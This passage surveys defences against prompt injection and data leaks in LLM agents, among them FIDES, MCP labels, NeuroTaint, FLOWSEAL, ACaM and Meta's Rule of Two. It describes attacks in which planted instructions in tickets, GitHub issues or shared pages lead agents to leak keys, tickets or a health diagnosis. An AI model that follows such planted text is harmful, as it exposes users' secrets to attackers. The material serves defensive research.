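Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1, both well behind current models. For the security tests, they used GPT-4o and paired every user task with every injection task from the same environment.

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES, whose model could open a variable and follow instructions it found there. The best of AgentDojo's existing defences, which removes tools that the task doesn't seem to need, let through 20. With policy checks on, no attack succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES.

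That zero excludes three successes that AgentDojo's own scoring counted against FIDES, which Costa and colleagues discounted after examining them by hand. Across their experiments, the successes they discounted included calls that the policy had blocked, harmless actions that it allowed, and text that an attacker had slanted, such as an enthusiastic recommendation for a particular hotel. They also marked as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used, but a company has no list of where attackers will write.

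The cost to ordinary work depended heavily on the model. These figures are averages over the four environments, with no attack under way.

| | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 41.9% | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| o1 | 84.0% | 44.4% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

Under the same policies, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. Costa and colleagues also report that, with the checks off, hiding results reduced task completion by only 6.3 points with o1. The reduction was 23.7 points with GPT-4o, because it often mixed up variable names or didn't use the second model when it should have.

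Someone deciding whether to adopt FIDES would probably compare an unprotected agent with FIDES running its checks. In that comparison, FIDES lowered o1's score by about 23 points and GPT-4o's by about 34. Part of the loss was by design. Over 40% of the banking and chat tasks were data dependent, and many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. On travel tasks, the basic agent with checks did better than FIDES with either model, since many travel tools were allowed to run even in an untrusted conversation.

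In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it saw a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates, but the descriptions were hidden in variables. It saw a large amount, guessed that the transaction was suspicious, and changed the password without reading the description. The policy allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

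### Later tests

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a system should be judged by how often a labelled agent still needs to ask a person for approval, not by completion rates, because an unprotected agent in a real company would stop to ask before each consequential action. The paper comes from the same Microsoft group as FIDES and reruns FIDES on AgentDojo with newer reasoning models. With o3-mini, the results were as follows:

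| Agent | Approvals needed across all tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |

They counted approvals only on tasks the agent finished, and assumed the person always answered correctly. They also built an agent, Prudentia, which has access to the labels and policies, so it can avoid opening variables needlessly. With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of the tasks without any approval. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks.

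No independent group seems to have repeated the AgentDojo comparison on the models of late 2026. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because current models resist its stock injections even without a defence. Repeating the comparison could still measure how many fewer tasks agents complete with the labels, but testing whether the labels improve security would require new attacks.

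FIDES's mechanisms, as implemented in Microsoft's agent software, were tested on three recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks, at most 3.3% of attacks succeeded under normal prompting. When the prompt encouraged the model to follow instructions embedded in what it read, between 5% and 31% succeeded, depending on the model and on whether FIDES was hiding untrusted results.

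The results were far worse on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 longer corporate scenarios, where 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded against the FIDES configurations. That is only slightly less than the 30% to 39.5% that succeeded against agents with permissive settings. The share of tasks completed fell from over 90% to between 36% and 46%. APPA stopped every attack and completed 87% to 91% of the tasks.

Kravchenko and colleagues were presenting a rival system, APPA, and wrote the FIDES policies themselves. Bench-Corp's scenarios depend on rules such as sending a document to one exact recipient, sending it only once, or getting a manager's approval first. APPA can express all of these rules, but the policies they wrote for FIDES expressed none of them. The labels may well have been correct at every step, but the policies didn't specify which calls the labels should block.

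## Where labels and policies come from, and how they fail

In the sales example, the reader lists came from the headers of Priya's and Marco's emails. A programmer had to write the code that turns an email's sender and recipients into a label, and someone had to write the rule that compares the readers on that label with the recipients of an outgoing message.

### Labels inside MCP messages

In June 2026, Microsoft described prototypes, some of them built with GitHub, that send labels through MCP. The protocol lets clients and servers attach extra information to a message in a field called `_meta`. Microsoft puts labels there, both in the client's request to call a tool and in the server's result. If Alex's agent posted to a team channel, the request might contain the following, with plain names where the real one has long identifiers:

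```
tool                     SendMessageToChannel
channel                  sales
content                  "The second-quarter figures are..."
_meta, for whole call    untrusted, public
_meta, for content       trusted, readers Alex and Priya
```

A label on one part of a message also covers everything nested inside that part, so nobody has to label every field. Software that doesn't recognise the labels ignores them, so old clients and servers keep working. But a label has no effect until a client checks it.

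Servers can send policies the same way. When a client requests the list of tools, each entry can include a policy or the name of a well-known one. Microsoft writes its policies in Rego, a language for access rules. The client evaluates the policy on the labelled call to decide whether to allow the call, deny it or ask a person. A policy can call a read-only tool on the server to look up facts, such as who is in a channel.

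GitHub's MCP server now has an option to return labels based on whether a repository is public or private, as in the Pacman example. This takes little work, since GitHub already records which repositories are private, but a repository's status is a rough guide to who wrote the text in it. If a developer pastes a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the server will label the report "trusted".

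Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, has experimental support for these labels. It keeps one label for the whole conversation, updates it after each tool result, and enforces policies for selected tools from the GitHub server. Microsoft says this support doesn't yet cover every tool or extend to other MCP servers. If a developer also connects a mail server, Copilot CLI doesn't check labels on mail sent through it.

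### The work for each tool

Since most servers don't return labels, Microsoft also released a gateway, a program that sits between the client and the servers and adds labels and policies for them. To set up a new server, someone has to do three things for each tool:

1. Write a schema for the tool's results, so that software can find fields such as the sender of an email.
2. Write a Python function that works out the labels on the result from the labels on the arguments.
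3. Write a Rego policy, or assign one of the built-in policies.

The 48 tools in the GAAP tests would need 48 schemas, 48 functions and up to 48 new policies. Whoever writes them has to know what each tool does with its arguments, and may have to revise them when the server changes. So far, Microsoft has set up the gateway for selected tools from its own Work IQ servers, which include mail and team chat.

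A cheaper method uses annotations that MCP already defines. A server can mark a tool as read-only, as destructive, or as "open world", meaning that it interacts with things outside the service, such as the web. Microsoft suggests these defaults:

| Annotations on the tool | Default policy |
|---|---|
| Read-only, not open world | Always allow |
| Read-only, open world | Allow only if all arguments are public |
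| Destructive | Ask the user |

The second row covers the web search that would send a customer's diagnosis to an outside company. The tool only reads data, but the search terms are private, so the client blocks the call.

The client can also infer labels by assuming that any argument may reappear in the result, that open-world tools return untrusted data, and that tools requiring a login return private data. These assumptions are cautious, but "private" doesn't specify who may read the data. With only that label, Alex's agent couldn't tell which mail Marco may see.

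### Two attempts to reduce the work

In *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, Ntousakis (2026) proposes labelling tools instead of data. In this system, SAMOS, a tool's developer or an administrator annotates the confidentiality of what the tool reads and of where it writes, each as "high" or "low". All calls pass through a gateway, which keeps a confidentiality level for the session and updates it after every call.

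Ntousakis applies SAMOS to the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated on the Pacman project. The agent lists the public issues, which sets the session's level to low. When the planted issue leads it to a private repository, the gateway blocks it from reading the files. The label rules described earlier would block the agent one step later, when it tries to write somewhere public. But SAMOS would also block a developer's agent that reads a public bug report and then needs private code to fix the bug. For work that mixes public and private data, Ntousakis suggests separate sessions with separate agents, but leaves this to future work.

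A single annotation also doesn't fit a tool that handles both public and private data. GitHub's tool for reading files works on both kinds of repository, so neither "high" nor "low" is always correct. Ntousakis offers two solutions. The tool could report with each result whether the repository is public or private, which goes back to labelling data. Or the developer could split it into one tool for public files and another for private ones, and the model would have to choose between them. If the public tool can't open private files, a wrong choice only causes an error.

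The thesis presents only this case and doesn't measure how many legitimate tasks SAMOS blocks or how long annotation takes. Ntousakis acknowledges that annotating by hand may not scale and cites a directory of more than 16,000 MCP servers. A later version of SAMOS might infer the annotations from a tool's source code and behaviour.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, January 2026), a proposal from Carnegie Mellon and three other universities, starts from the harm an agent could do. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

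To anticipate such cases, they adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that safety engineers use in aviation. The developer lists the people the agent affects, what each of them values, and how the agent's behaviour could cost them that. For the calendar agent, this produces two rules:

- An email must not include details that are private to people other than its recipient. Event details are private to anyone not attending the event.
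- After changing an event, the agent must email every attendee.

Software can work out the label for the first rule from the attendee list already stored in the calendar. The second rule requires an action, and neither a confidentiality label nor an integrity label can require one. The developer then decides which flows to block, require, allow without asking, or send to the user for confirmation.

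Doshi and colleagues would also require MCP servers to provide labels for what a tool can do, whether its data is confidential, and how far to trust its output. Some labels could have the value "unsure", which would trigger a confirmation. Server authors would then do, once for everyone, much of the work that each agent's developer does now, but someone would still have to label every tool.

Their only result so far comes from Alloy, a program that searches all sequences of steps up to a certain length for one that breaks a rule. Without policies, Alloy quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an outside email. With the policies it found none, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. This test checks the logic of the rules, assuming all the labels are correct. When the proposal appeared, the team hadn't built the program that would enforce the rules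 and reported no measurements of the work saved.

### Missing, wrong and dishonest labels

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes the version of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats that tool's output as trusted and public.

The article's example is an agent that sorts GitHub issues. An attacker plants an issue with instructions to read `.env`, a file that often contains keys, and post its contents as a public comment. The framework lets the agent read the file but blocks the comment, because the file-reading tool labels its output private. If the developer had forgotten that label, the framework would apparently have let the keys through. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted. That wouldn't help here, because the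 conversation is already untrusted after the agent reads the issue, so the tool's output would also have to be private by default.

A wrong label may be harder to notice than a missing one. Suppose the labelling function for a document store reads each file's sharing list but not a stricter rule on the folder. The label will include readers the folder rule excludes, and the agent will send the file to some of them without any error. If the label included too few readers, users would soon complain about blocked messages.

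A server's owner can also lie. Most research on labels for agents assumes that owners don't. Costa and colleagues trust tool descriptions, while Kolluri and colleagues and Ntousakis trust the tools themselves, so their results don't apply to malicious servers. Under the defaults in the table above, the owner of a weather server could mark its tool read-only and not open world, and the client would send it any data without a check.

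Doshi and colleagues note that MCP advises clients to treat tools as untrusted. They suggest that companies use only trusted vendors or require someone to certify the labels before they connect a tool. Companies may eventually be able to check some labels against a tool's code.

Some annotations can be enforced, so the developer's honesty doesn't have to matter. SAMOS has optional annotations for the network addresses, files and programs that a tool needs. Ntousakis proposes using them to configure the container the tool runs in, so that a calculator whose developer declares no need for the network has no network access. A developer who understates what a tool needs only breaks their own tool. This works for servers that the user or company runs, but the owner of a remote server can do anything with the data it receives.

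### Influence without matching text

Even if the source's label is correct, software can lose track of what the data influenced. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. An agent can reword a secret. It can also act on a text without copying any of it, for example by following a planted search result that tells it to submit its findings to an outside address. Or it can save a confidential forecast in its memory and use it in a report days later, after the program that tracked the labels has closed.

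Their system, NeuroTaint, examines the log of a finished run. For each sink, it looks for copied text, then similar wording, then similar meaning, comparing the whole source and smaller pieces of it. If it finds no match, it replaces the source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. It also saves labels with the agent's stored notes, so it can trace the report back to the forecast. Because NeuroTaint works offline, it can detect a leak afterward but can't block it.

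Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, information from an untrusted source was supposed to reach or influence a sink. The table shows how many scenarios each system flagged and lists some of the harder types separately.

| Type of scenario | Scenarios | NeuroTaint | FIDES version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several rounds of rewriting | 42 | 35 | 31 |
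| Across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Source influences only the choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Unlabelled source, or one marked as trusted | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| All scenarios with a flow | 200 | 187 | 108 |
| All scenarios without a flow | 200 | 16 | 106 |

On F1, a score that combines missed flows and false alarms, NeuroTaint got 0.928 and the FIDES version 0.522.

The comparison is probably unfair to FIDES. The version that Cai and colleagues tested mainly looks for a known path from a source tool to a sink tool. The original labels the whole conversation when untrusted text enters it, so rewriting the text can't remove the label. The tested version also flagged nothing on four frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 missed flows. This may be due to the test setup. Many of its false alarms arise because FIDES is meant to block anything that untrusted text could have influenced,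 whether or not it did.

Costa and colleagues' design keeps labels on data stored across sessions, but this works only if the storage tool saves the labels and returns them later. Someone has to program that for each kind of memory an agent uses.

Searching for similar meanings can produce false alarms. NeuroTaint flagged all 14 scenarios in which the agent's output was on the same topic as the source but didn't come from it, and these make up most of its false alarms.

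### Asking a model to check

A language model can judge a message without labels, so it's an obvious substitute when nobody has written them. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, tested this in June 2026 with a tax rule that allows businesses to deduct only 50% of meal expenses. The researchers gave two frontier models a description of the rule, a database query that turned receipts into deductible expenses, and the query's results. They asked whether the query broke the rule. In each setting, five queries broke the rule and five didn't.

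Neither model was right more than half the time. GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus only because it rejected every query. This was a small test with one rule, but DAPLab plausibly suggests that the models failed because they couldn't see which receipt each expense came from.

DAPLab instead rewrites the query so that the database enforces the rule while running it. The database drops any expense that comes from a meal receipt and exceeds 50%. In one test of a different policy, this added 0.11 milliseconds to a 100-millisecond query. The check relies on the category recorded for each receipt, so a restaurant bill filed as office supplies would pass. It also works only between database tables. DAPLab hasn't yet extended it to data passed between an agent's tool calls, or to receipts that the agent first copies into another table.

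Models seem to do better when other software has already found the data flow. Cai and colleagues gave several models the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged and asked which actions to block. Claude Opus 4.6 chose to block 179 of the 187 real flows and none of the 16 false alarms. Its instructions were to treat the benchmark's test markers as sensitive data, which made the decision easier than it would be in an office.

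A model that checks messages can also be misled. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Jane's agent has information about Mark's mental health diagnosis, which his ex-wife, Emily, wants to find out. Emily makes a shared page that lists true and false diagnoses and asks the agent to delete the incorrect ones. The entries that remain reveal the diagnosis. One earlier defence instructed the agent to follow a strict consent procedure whenever someone requested information. Under this attack, the agent still leaked 75.6% of the sensitive items because it didn't recognise the clean-up as a request for information.

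In a smaller test on live Gmail and Notion accounts, a separate model advised the agent whether each disclosure was proper. Emily's page described the clean-up as coordinating medical treatment, and the model accepted that description and approved the disclosure. The agent leaked 34.7% of the sensitive items in these tests.

Shim and colleagues' own system, FLOWSEAL, combines code with a model. Before the agent starts, either the data's owner or software registers each sensitive record and who may receive it. FLOWSEAL then handles each message or shared edit in three steps.

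1. Code intercepts the call and identifies the recipient. It allows calls to approved recipients and blocks calls to banned ones.
2. For any other recipient, the code collects the sensitive records that the recipient isn't authorised to see.
3. A separate model receives only those records and the proposed text. It answers "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", and the code acts on the answer.

With FLOWSEAL, the clean-up attack leaked 2.3% of the items instead of 75.6%. In another attack, where Emily asked the agent to fill in its section of a shared page, leakage fell from 52.2% to 0.5%. FLOWSEAL leaked nothing on the live accounts. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best instruction-based defence.

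Much of this result depends on the model in step 3. When Shim and colleagues replaced its answer with "BLOCKED" every time, the shared-page attack leaked 1.3% of the items, but the agent completed no harmless tasks. When they replaced it with "SAFE", the agent completed 79.4% of the tasks and leaked 24.9% of the items. The code prevents the agent from skipping the check, but the model makes the difficult decision. The paper's security proof also depends on the model, since it rules out a leak unless the model wrongly answers "SAFE". The model doesn't see Emily's messages, but it reads the text that the agent proposes to send, so an attacker might get the agent to include a sentence that makes the model approve it. The study didn't cover prompt injection.

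FLOWSEAL also depends on people registering data and classifying tools correctly. In one test, it released a health detail that nobody had registered. Its published algorithm runs a tool without a check if the tool isn't on its lists of reading, writing and sharing tools. FLOWSEAL can also be too cautious. When the owner was willing to consent, the agent delivered the requested information in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences, partly because the agent asked for consent less often with FLOWSEAL.

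Shim and colleagues claim that FIDES is vulnerable to their attacks because it leaves all its policy enforcement to the language model. This doesn't match the design that Costa and colleagues published, in which the model can only request a consequential call and a separate policy engine decides whether it runs. Emily might persuade the model to request an edit, but that wouldn't affect the policy engine's decision. Microsoft also put the check in ordinary code that runs before the tool. Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES, explaining that it has a different purpose and that they couldn't connect it to their benchmark.

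FIDES could still fail against the clean-up attack if nobody has labeled Mark's diagnosis with the people who may read it. Someone would also need to write a policy that treats deleting a line from a shared page as a consequential action, or as a message to everyone who can see the page.

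## Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden flow

A company could write a sensible policy for each of its tools and still leak data, because a rule about one call doesn't cover what several calls do together. The Pacman attack succeeded this way without violating any permissions.

Denning's order of security classes prevents permitted steps from adding up to a forbidden flow, because allowing two flows in a row also means allowing the combined flow. Ordinary permissions have no such rule. One administrator may let support software read customer records, and another may let it send messages to customers, without either checking whether one customer's record could reach another customer. In conventional software, a programmer sets the order of the steps, but in an agent the model's output determines it at run time, and anyone whose text enters the model's input may influence it.

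### Agents that recruit a more powerful colleague

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal work. If one of its Now Assist agents can't finish a task alone, an orchestrator looks for another agent on its team that can. According to AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for such platforms, this works when the underlying model supports it, the agents belong to the same team, and each agent is marked as discoverable. All of these conditions hold by default, and agents deployed to the same chat channel join the same team automatically.

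Aaron Costello, who led AppOmni's security research, tested this with two agents that only an administrator could use. One read and summarised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Costello also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but couldn't read other people's. That user filed a ticket containing a planted instruction. When the administrator set the summarising agent to work on the ticket, it followed the instruction and used the records agent to copy the contents of someone else's ticket into the user's ticket. The user could then read those contents by opening their own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

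The agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started them, so they were permitted to take each of these steps. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an ordinary user administrator rights and to email records out of the company. The request here gained authority when it passed to an agent with wider powers, whereas a macaroon can only lose authority as agents pass it on.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. The Hacker News (2025) quotes his own warning that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". ServiceNow updated its documentation and emailed its customers about the risk, but AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reported in early 2026 that the feature was still on by default. ServiceNow has a commercial reason to leave it on, since customers are buying specialised agents that combine to do larger jobs. Costello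 thinks customers should have to turn the feature on themselves. He also said that only a human in the loop would fix the problem, and conceded that this would undercut the automation.

AppOmni advises requiring a person's approval before privileged tools run and splitting agents into small teams, each with only the agents that one task needs. A harmless agent that follows a planted instruction then can't reach a powerful one outside its team. Splitting agents up this way limits the damage to what the team can do, so it helps much less when a single task needs both agents.

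### Approving a command and publishing its output

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes similar failures in July 2026 in automated coding pipelines, where an agent handles pull requests with nobody checking each step. Elad Meged, an engineer at the security company Novee, tested pipelines from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on those companies' own repositories.

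Suppose an agent in such a pipeline needs approval to run a command that only reads a file. Approving it is reasonable because the command can't damage anything. Posting the output on the pull request is also reasonable because contributors need to see the results of a check. But if the file contains a key, the two steps together publish it. Meged argues that a command is no longer effectively read-only once its output goes to a public page.

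Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets in Meged's tests. Anthropic fixed each hole he reported and paid him for it, but he kept finding other routes. The last one involved no connection to an attacker's server, no writes and no logs. In workflows built on OpenAI's Codex, one stage could leave material in a shared workspace that the next stage treated as trusted. The Google finding sounds more like an ordinary bug, since the software didn't enforce a restriction that the operator had set. These are mostly Meged's own descriptions, given before he presented the technical details, though Google's security advisory assigned the highest possible severity score.

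Meged recommends checking trust again wherever something uses an output, instead of relying on a decision from an earlier stage. Checking the model's tool calls may not be enough. If the pipeline posts the output by default, the model never makes a call to send it, so a policy engine that checks only the model's calls can't block the post.

### Never all three at once

The simplest structural solution is never to give one agent all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted input and an outbound channel. The system then doesn't have to label data or judge individual calls, because the agent lacks one of the three parts whatever order it calls its tools in.

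Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that MCP makes the combination easy to create by accident because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. Vendors usually fixed this flaw in single products by closing the channel through which data left, but no vendor can do that for a combination the user has assembled. The outbound channel is also the hardest part to recognise, since even a tool that only loads an image can send data out.

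Willison doesn't trust products that claim to filter out malicious instructions, and he calls a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security. His *New prompt injection papers* (2025) summarises *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences. Most of these had originally been reported to let almost no attacks through. Attackers who could keep adjusting their attempts beat most of them over 90% of the time, and human attackers in a competition with 500 participants defeated all 12.

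Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must have a person's approval or some other reliable check on what it does. Meta describes a hypothetical agent for each permitted pair.

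| What the agent gives up | Meta's example | What it can't do on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | A coding agent that changes a company's internal systems | Read material from unknown authors |
| Private data | A research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms | Use the user's logged-in accounts |
| Changing state or communicating | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details | Make a booking, pay a deposit or open a web address it composed itself |

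An email assistant that reads strangers' messages, searches the whole mailbox and sends replies breaks both rules. It could satisfy Meta's rule by reading mail only from trusted senders, working without access to the private mailbox, or having a person check any draft to an untrusted recipient before sending it.

The Rule of Two restricts some work that the trifecta allows. Suppose a coding agent reads public bug reports and commits fixes to a private repository, but can't send anything outside. It can't leak the code, so it avoids the trifecta. But a commit changes state, so under Meta's rule somebody has to review it. Willison welcomed this at first, because a planted instruction can do worse than steal data. In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, he objected that the rule still permits untrusted input together with the power to change state, a combination that can do harm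 even without private data. For example, an agent that edits a public website after reading strangers' comments could deface it.

Meta warns that its rule is not sufficient protection and doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. In the sales example, Alex's agent satisfies the rule if it reads mail only from colleagues, because it then takes no untrusted input, but it can still send Priya's figures to Marco.

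Counting properties one agent at a time can also mislead. The ServiceNow agent that summarised tickets read strangers' text and private records but apparently couldn't change anything itself. It could make changes through another agent, so the count has to cover every agent it can reach. Memory causes a similar problem across sessions. Meta treats a new session with an empty context as a fresh start, but an agent that saves text from a web page on Monday may read it on Tuesday, in a session with access to private data and an outbound channel.

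### Finding the combinations in the code

Both rules depend on someone knowing what each tool can do. Most people, like the model, rely on the tool's description, but nothing ensures that it matches the code. Santra, Kirat and colleagues cite research in *ACaM* (2026) that found mismatches in 10% to 13% of the cases examined. Their program, also called ACaM, analyzes an agent's source code before deployment to determine what its tools can do in combination.

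Their running example is an agent with two tools, which work roughly like this:

```
get_news(topic):
    shared["language"] = "en"
    shared["token"]    = the key for the news service
    fetch headlines from the news service, using the key

sync_prefs():
    send everything in shared to the preferences server
```

Each tool looks fine on its own. `get_news` has to send its key to the news service to log in, and `sync_prefs` is supposed to send the user's preferences. But if the model calls `get_news` and then `sync_prefs`, the news key goes to a preferences server that doesn't need it.

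ACaM finds the leak in five stages.

1. It maps the agent's tools and the channels between them, such as shared variables, files and network connections. It gives each channel a starting label. Here the stored key is secret, the shared variable is internal and the network is public.
2. It prepares 19 standard questions about each tool, such as whether the tool reads a secret or could leak one. A language model adds questions specific to this agent.
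3. It traces data through the code, analysing tools that write to a channel before tools that read from it. When it sees that `get_news` stores a key in the shared variable, it relabels that part of the variable as secret.
4. It answers every question that the code alone can settle. A language model answers the rest but can't change an answer that the code has settled. If an answer depends on another tool, ACaM records the condition.
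5. It combines the answers for all the tools and resolves the conditions, until nothing changes.

| Tool | Question | Answer for the tool alone | Answer for the whole agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_news` | Does it read a secret? | Yes | Yes |
| `get_news` | Could it leak a secret itself? | No | No |
| `sync_prefs` | Does it read a secret? | Only if `get_news` stores one | Yes |
| `sync_prefs` | Could it leak a secret? | Only if `get_news` stores one | Yes |

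The result is a graph that ordinary software can search for a path from a secret to an outside destination. ACaM also traces untrusted text, separately from secrets. If it used a single scale from public to secret, text combining a web page with a key would be labeled only as secret, and the label wouldn't show that a stranger had written part of it. Since nobody can predict which tools the model will call, ACaM assumes that anything one tool returns to the model could reach any other tool the model can call.

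Santra and colleagues collected 43 agents from public GitHub repositories, including nine multi-agent systems. For the tests with known answers, they took ten of these agents, made 14 altered copies with hidden leaks, and annotated all 24 by hand.

| Method | Answers to the 19 questions (macro-F1) | Reconstruction of planted leaks |
|---|---|---|
| ACaM | 0.983 | 0.980 |
| ACaM without a language model | 0.934 | Not tested |
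| Language model alone | 0.814 | 0.903 |
| Best conventional code analyser | Not tested | 0.342 |

The scores for the language model alone use whichever prompting method worked best on each agent, an advantage a real user wouldn't have. The reconstruction scores also understate the difference that matters here, because each one averages seven facts about a leak, including the secret, the place where it leaves and the steps in between. Language models were good at identifying the secret and where it leaves, but got the full sequence of steps wrong 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM. A reviewer who asks a model to read the code may therefore learn that there is a key and an outgoing connection without learning that the key is sent through that connection.

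In the 43 unmodified agents, ACaM found 123 paths that it rated critical, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all of them existed in the code. Only 16 exposed a credential or other secret, and the other 107 could let someone run their own code. ACaM also reported about 1,800 less severe paths, of which 1,692 let untrusted text reach the model. That is about 39 per agent, more than most developers would examine one by one, and only another language model checked them. An agent that reads the web will have such paths however carefully it is written.

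The researchers built working attacks for ten of the findings. All ten succeeded with a small model that had little safety training. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked the blunt versions, but all ten succeeded against it with subtler wording. The researchers didn't test larger models. At least two of the attacks ran as the agent started up, before any model had made a decision, so a better model couldn't have stopped them.

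An ACaM scan costs about 77 cents and takes about a minute per agent, so a company could repeat it whenever a tool changes. But ACaM needs Python source code, so it can't scan remote MCP servers that belong to someone else. It marks code it can't analyse as unknown instead of safe. It can miss a leak when a program determines a file's name at run time, because it assumes by default that such a file isn't secret. ACaM only reports paths, so someone still has to remove a tool, change the code or add a run-time check.

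### Fixing the plan before any tool runs

ACaM must account for every order in which a model might call its tools. SPA, Girrens and Wang's planning system, has only one order to check, because a model writes the complete plan before any tool runs. If a tool call in the plan would break a label rule, SPA rejects the whole plan. If the only problem is that the plan would show the user a restricted item, SPA blanks out that item and delivers the rest. Text in a support ticket couldn't add a step or recruit another agent, because the model that writes the plan never sees a tool's results.

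This would be of limited use if an attacker could wait for the next request, so Girrens and Wang also designed a memory that keeps labels between requests. For example, the agent might fetch the invoice with an attacker's account number one day and pay it the next.

1. On Monday, Alex asks the agent to fetch an invoice from Acme and remember the details. The planning model writes a plan, which includes a short description of what each result will be.
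2. SPA checks the plan and runs it. The invoice comes from outside, so its label is untrusted.
3. SPA stores the invoice and its label where the planning model can't read them. The model can see only the description, the data format and which request produced the result.
4. On Tuesday, Alex asks the agent to pay the invoice. The model recognises the description and writes a plan that retrieves the invoice and pays it.
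5. The checker restores Monday's label and finds that an untrusted account number would reach the payment tool. It rejects the plan.

SPA doesn't return the rejection to the planning model or let it try again. Otherwise, the model could keep revising an unsafe plan until it found a version that passed. The drawback is that a careless mistake in a harmless plan also ends the request.

To test the memory, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests. With label checks on, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with none on the original single-request tasks. In two of the successes, SPA had rejected the plan and the user's task was never completed, so these may be scoring errors.

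However, the labels had little left to prevent, because only 0.3% of attacks succeeded with the checks off. The rate rose only to 0.6% even when the planning model could read the stored results, which is the danger the design is meant to remove. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark's attack barely tests instructions that lie dormant until a later request. These results therefore give little evidence of how well labelled memory would hold up against someone trying to exploit it.

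Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 62.5% to 35.3% when the checks were on. This 27-point drop is close to the 24-point drop on single requests. About 45% of the trials with checks ended because SPA rejected the plan. The memory itself worked fairly well. When an earlier request had stored the result that a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it 89.9% of the time with the checks on and 95.4% with them off. If cases where the earlier request stored nothing are counted as failures, the figures are 73.4% and 80.1%.

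SPA can also hide the installed tools' names and descriptions from the planning model, in case one of them contains a planted instruction. The model then plans with tools it makes up, and software tries to match them to real ones. About three-quarters of the trials failed at matching. With the label checks on, the agent completed fewer than 10% of its tasks.

### How one sensitive read spreads

When an agent has no fixed plan, labels have to follow its conversation, and they only ever become stricter. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied the resulting label creep at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. They used a simulation with two labels, low and high, and measured utility loss as

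utility loss = high-sensitivity tool calls ÷ all tool calls

A call counts as high-sensitivity if it brings in sensitive data or if the agent making it already has the high label. The simulated agents are stateful, so an agent that gets the high label keeps it.

Suppose Alex gives one stateful agent a task that requires five calls, and only the salary file is sensitive. No call depends on another's result, so the agent can make them in any order.

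| Call | Salary file first | Label | Salary file last | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the salary file | High | Check the calendar | Low |
| 2 | Check the calendar | High | Search for a venue | Low |
| 3 | Search for a venue | High | Order lunch | Low |
| 4 | Order lunch | High | Post a notice | Low |
| 5 | Post a notice | High | Read the salary file | High |
| Utility loss | | 5/5 | | 1/5 |

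The agent does the same work either way, but the loss is 100% in one order and 20% in the other. If the only sensitive read is call number k out of m, the loss is (m − k + 1)/m. For example, reading the salary file third out of five calls gives a loss of 3/5, or 60%.

The measure counts calls that a policy might block, so a loss of 5/5 doesn't mean that all five calls fail. A policy would probably block only the venue search, the lunch order and the notice, which send something out, and still let the agent check the calendar. The agent also can't always leave sensitive reads until the end. If Alex wants the notice to announce the new pay scale, the agent has to read the salary file before it writes the notice.

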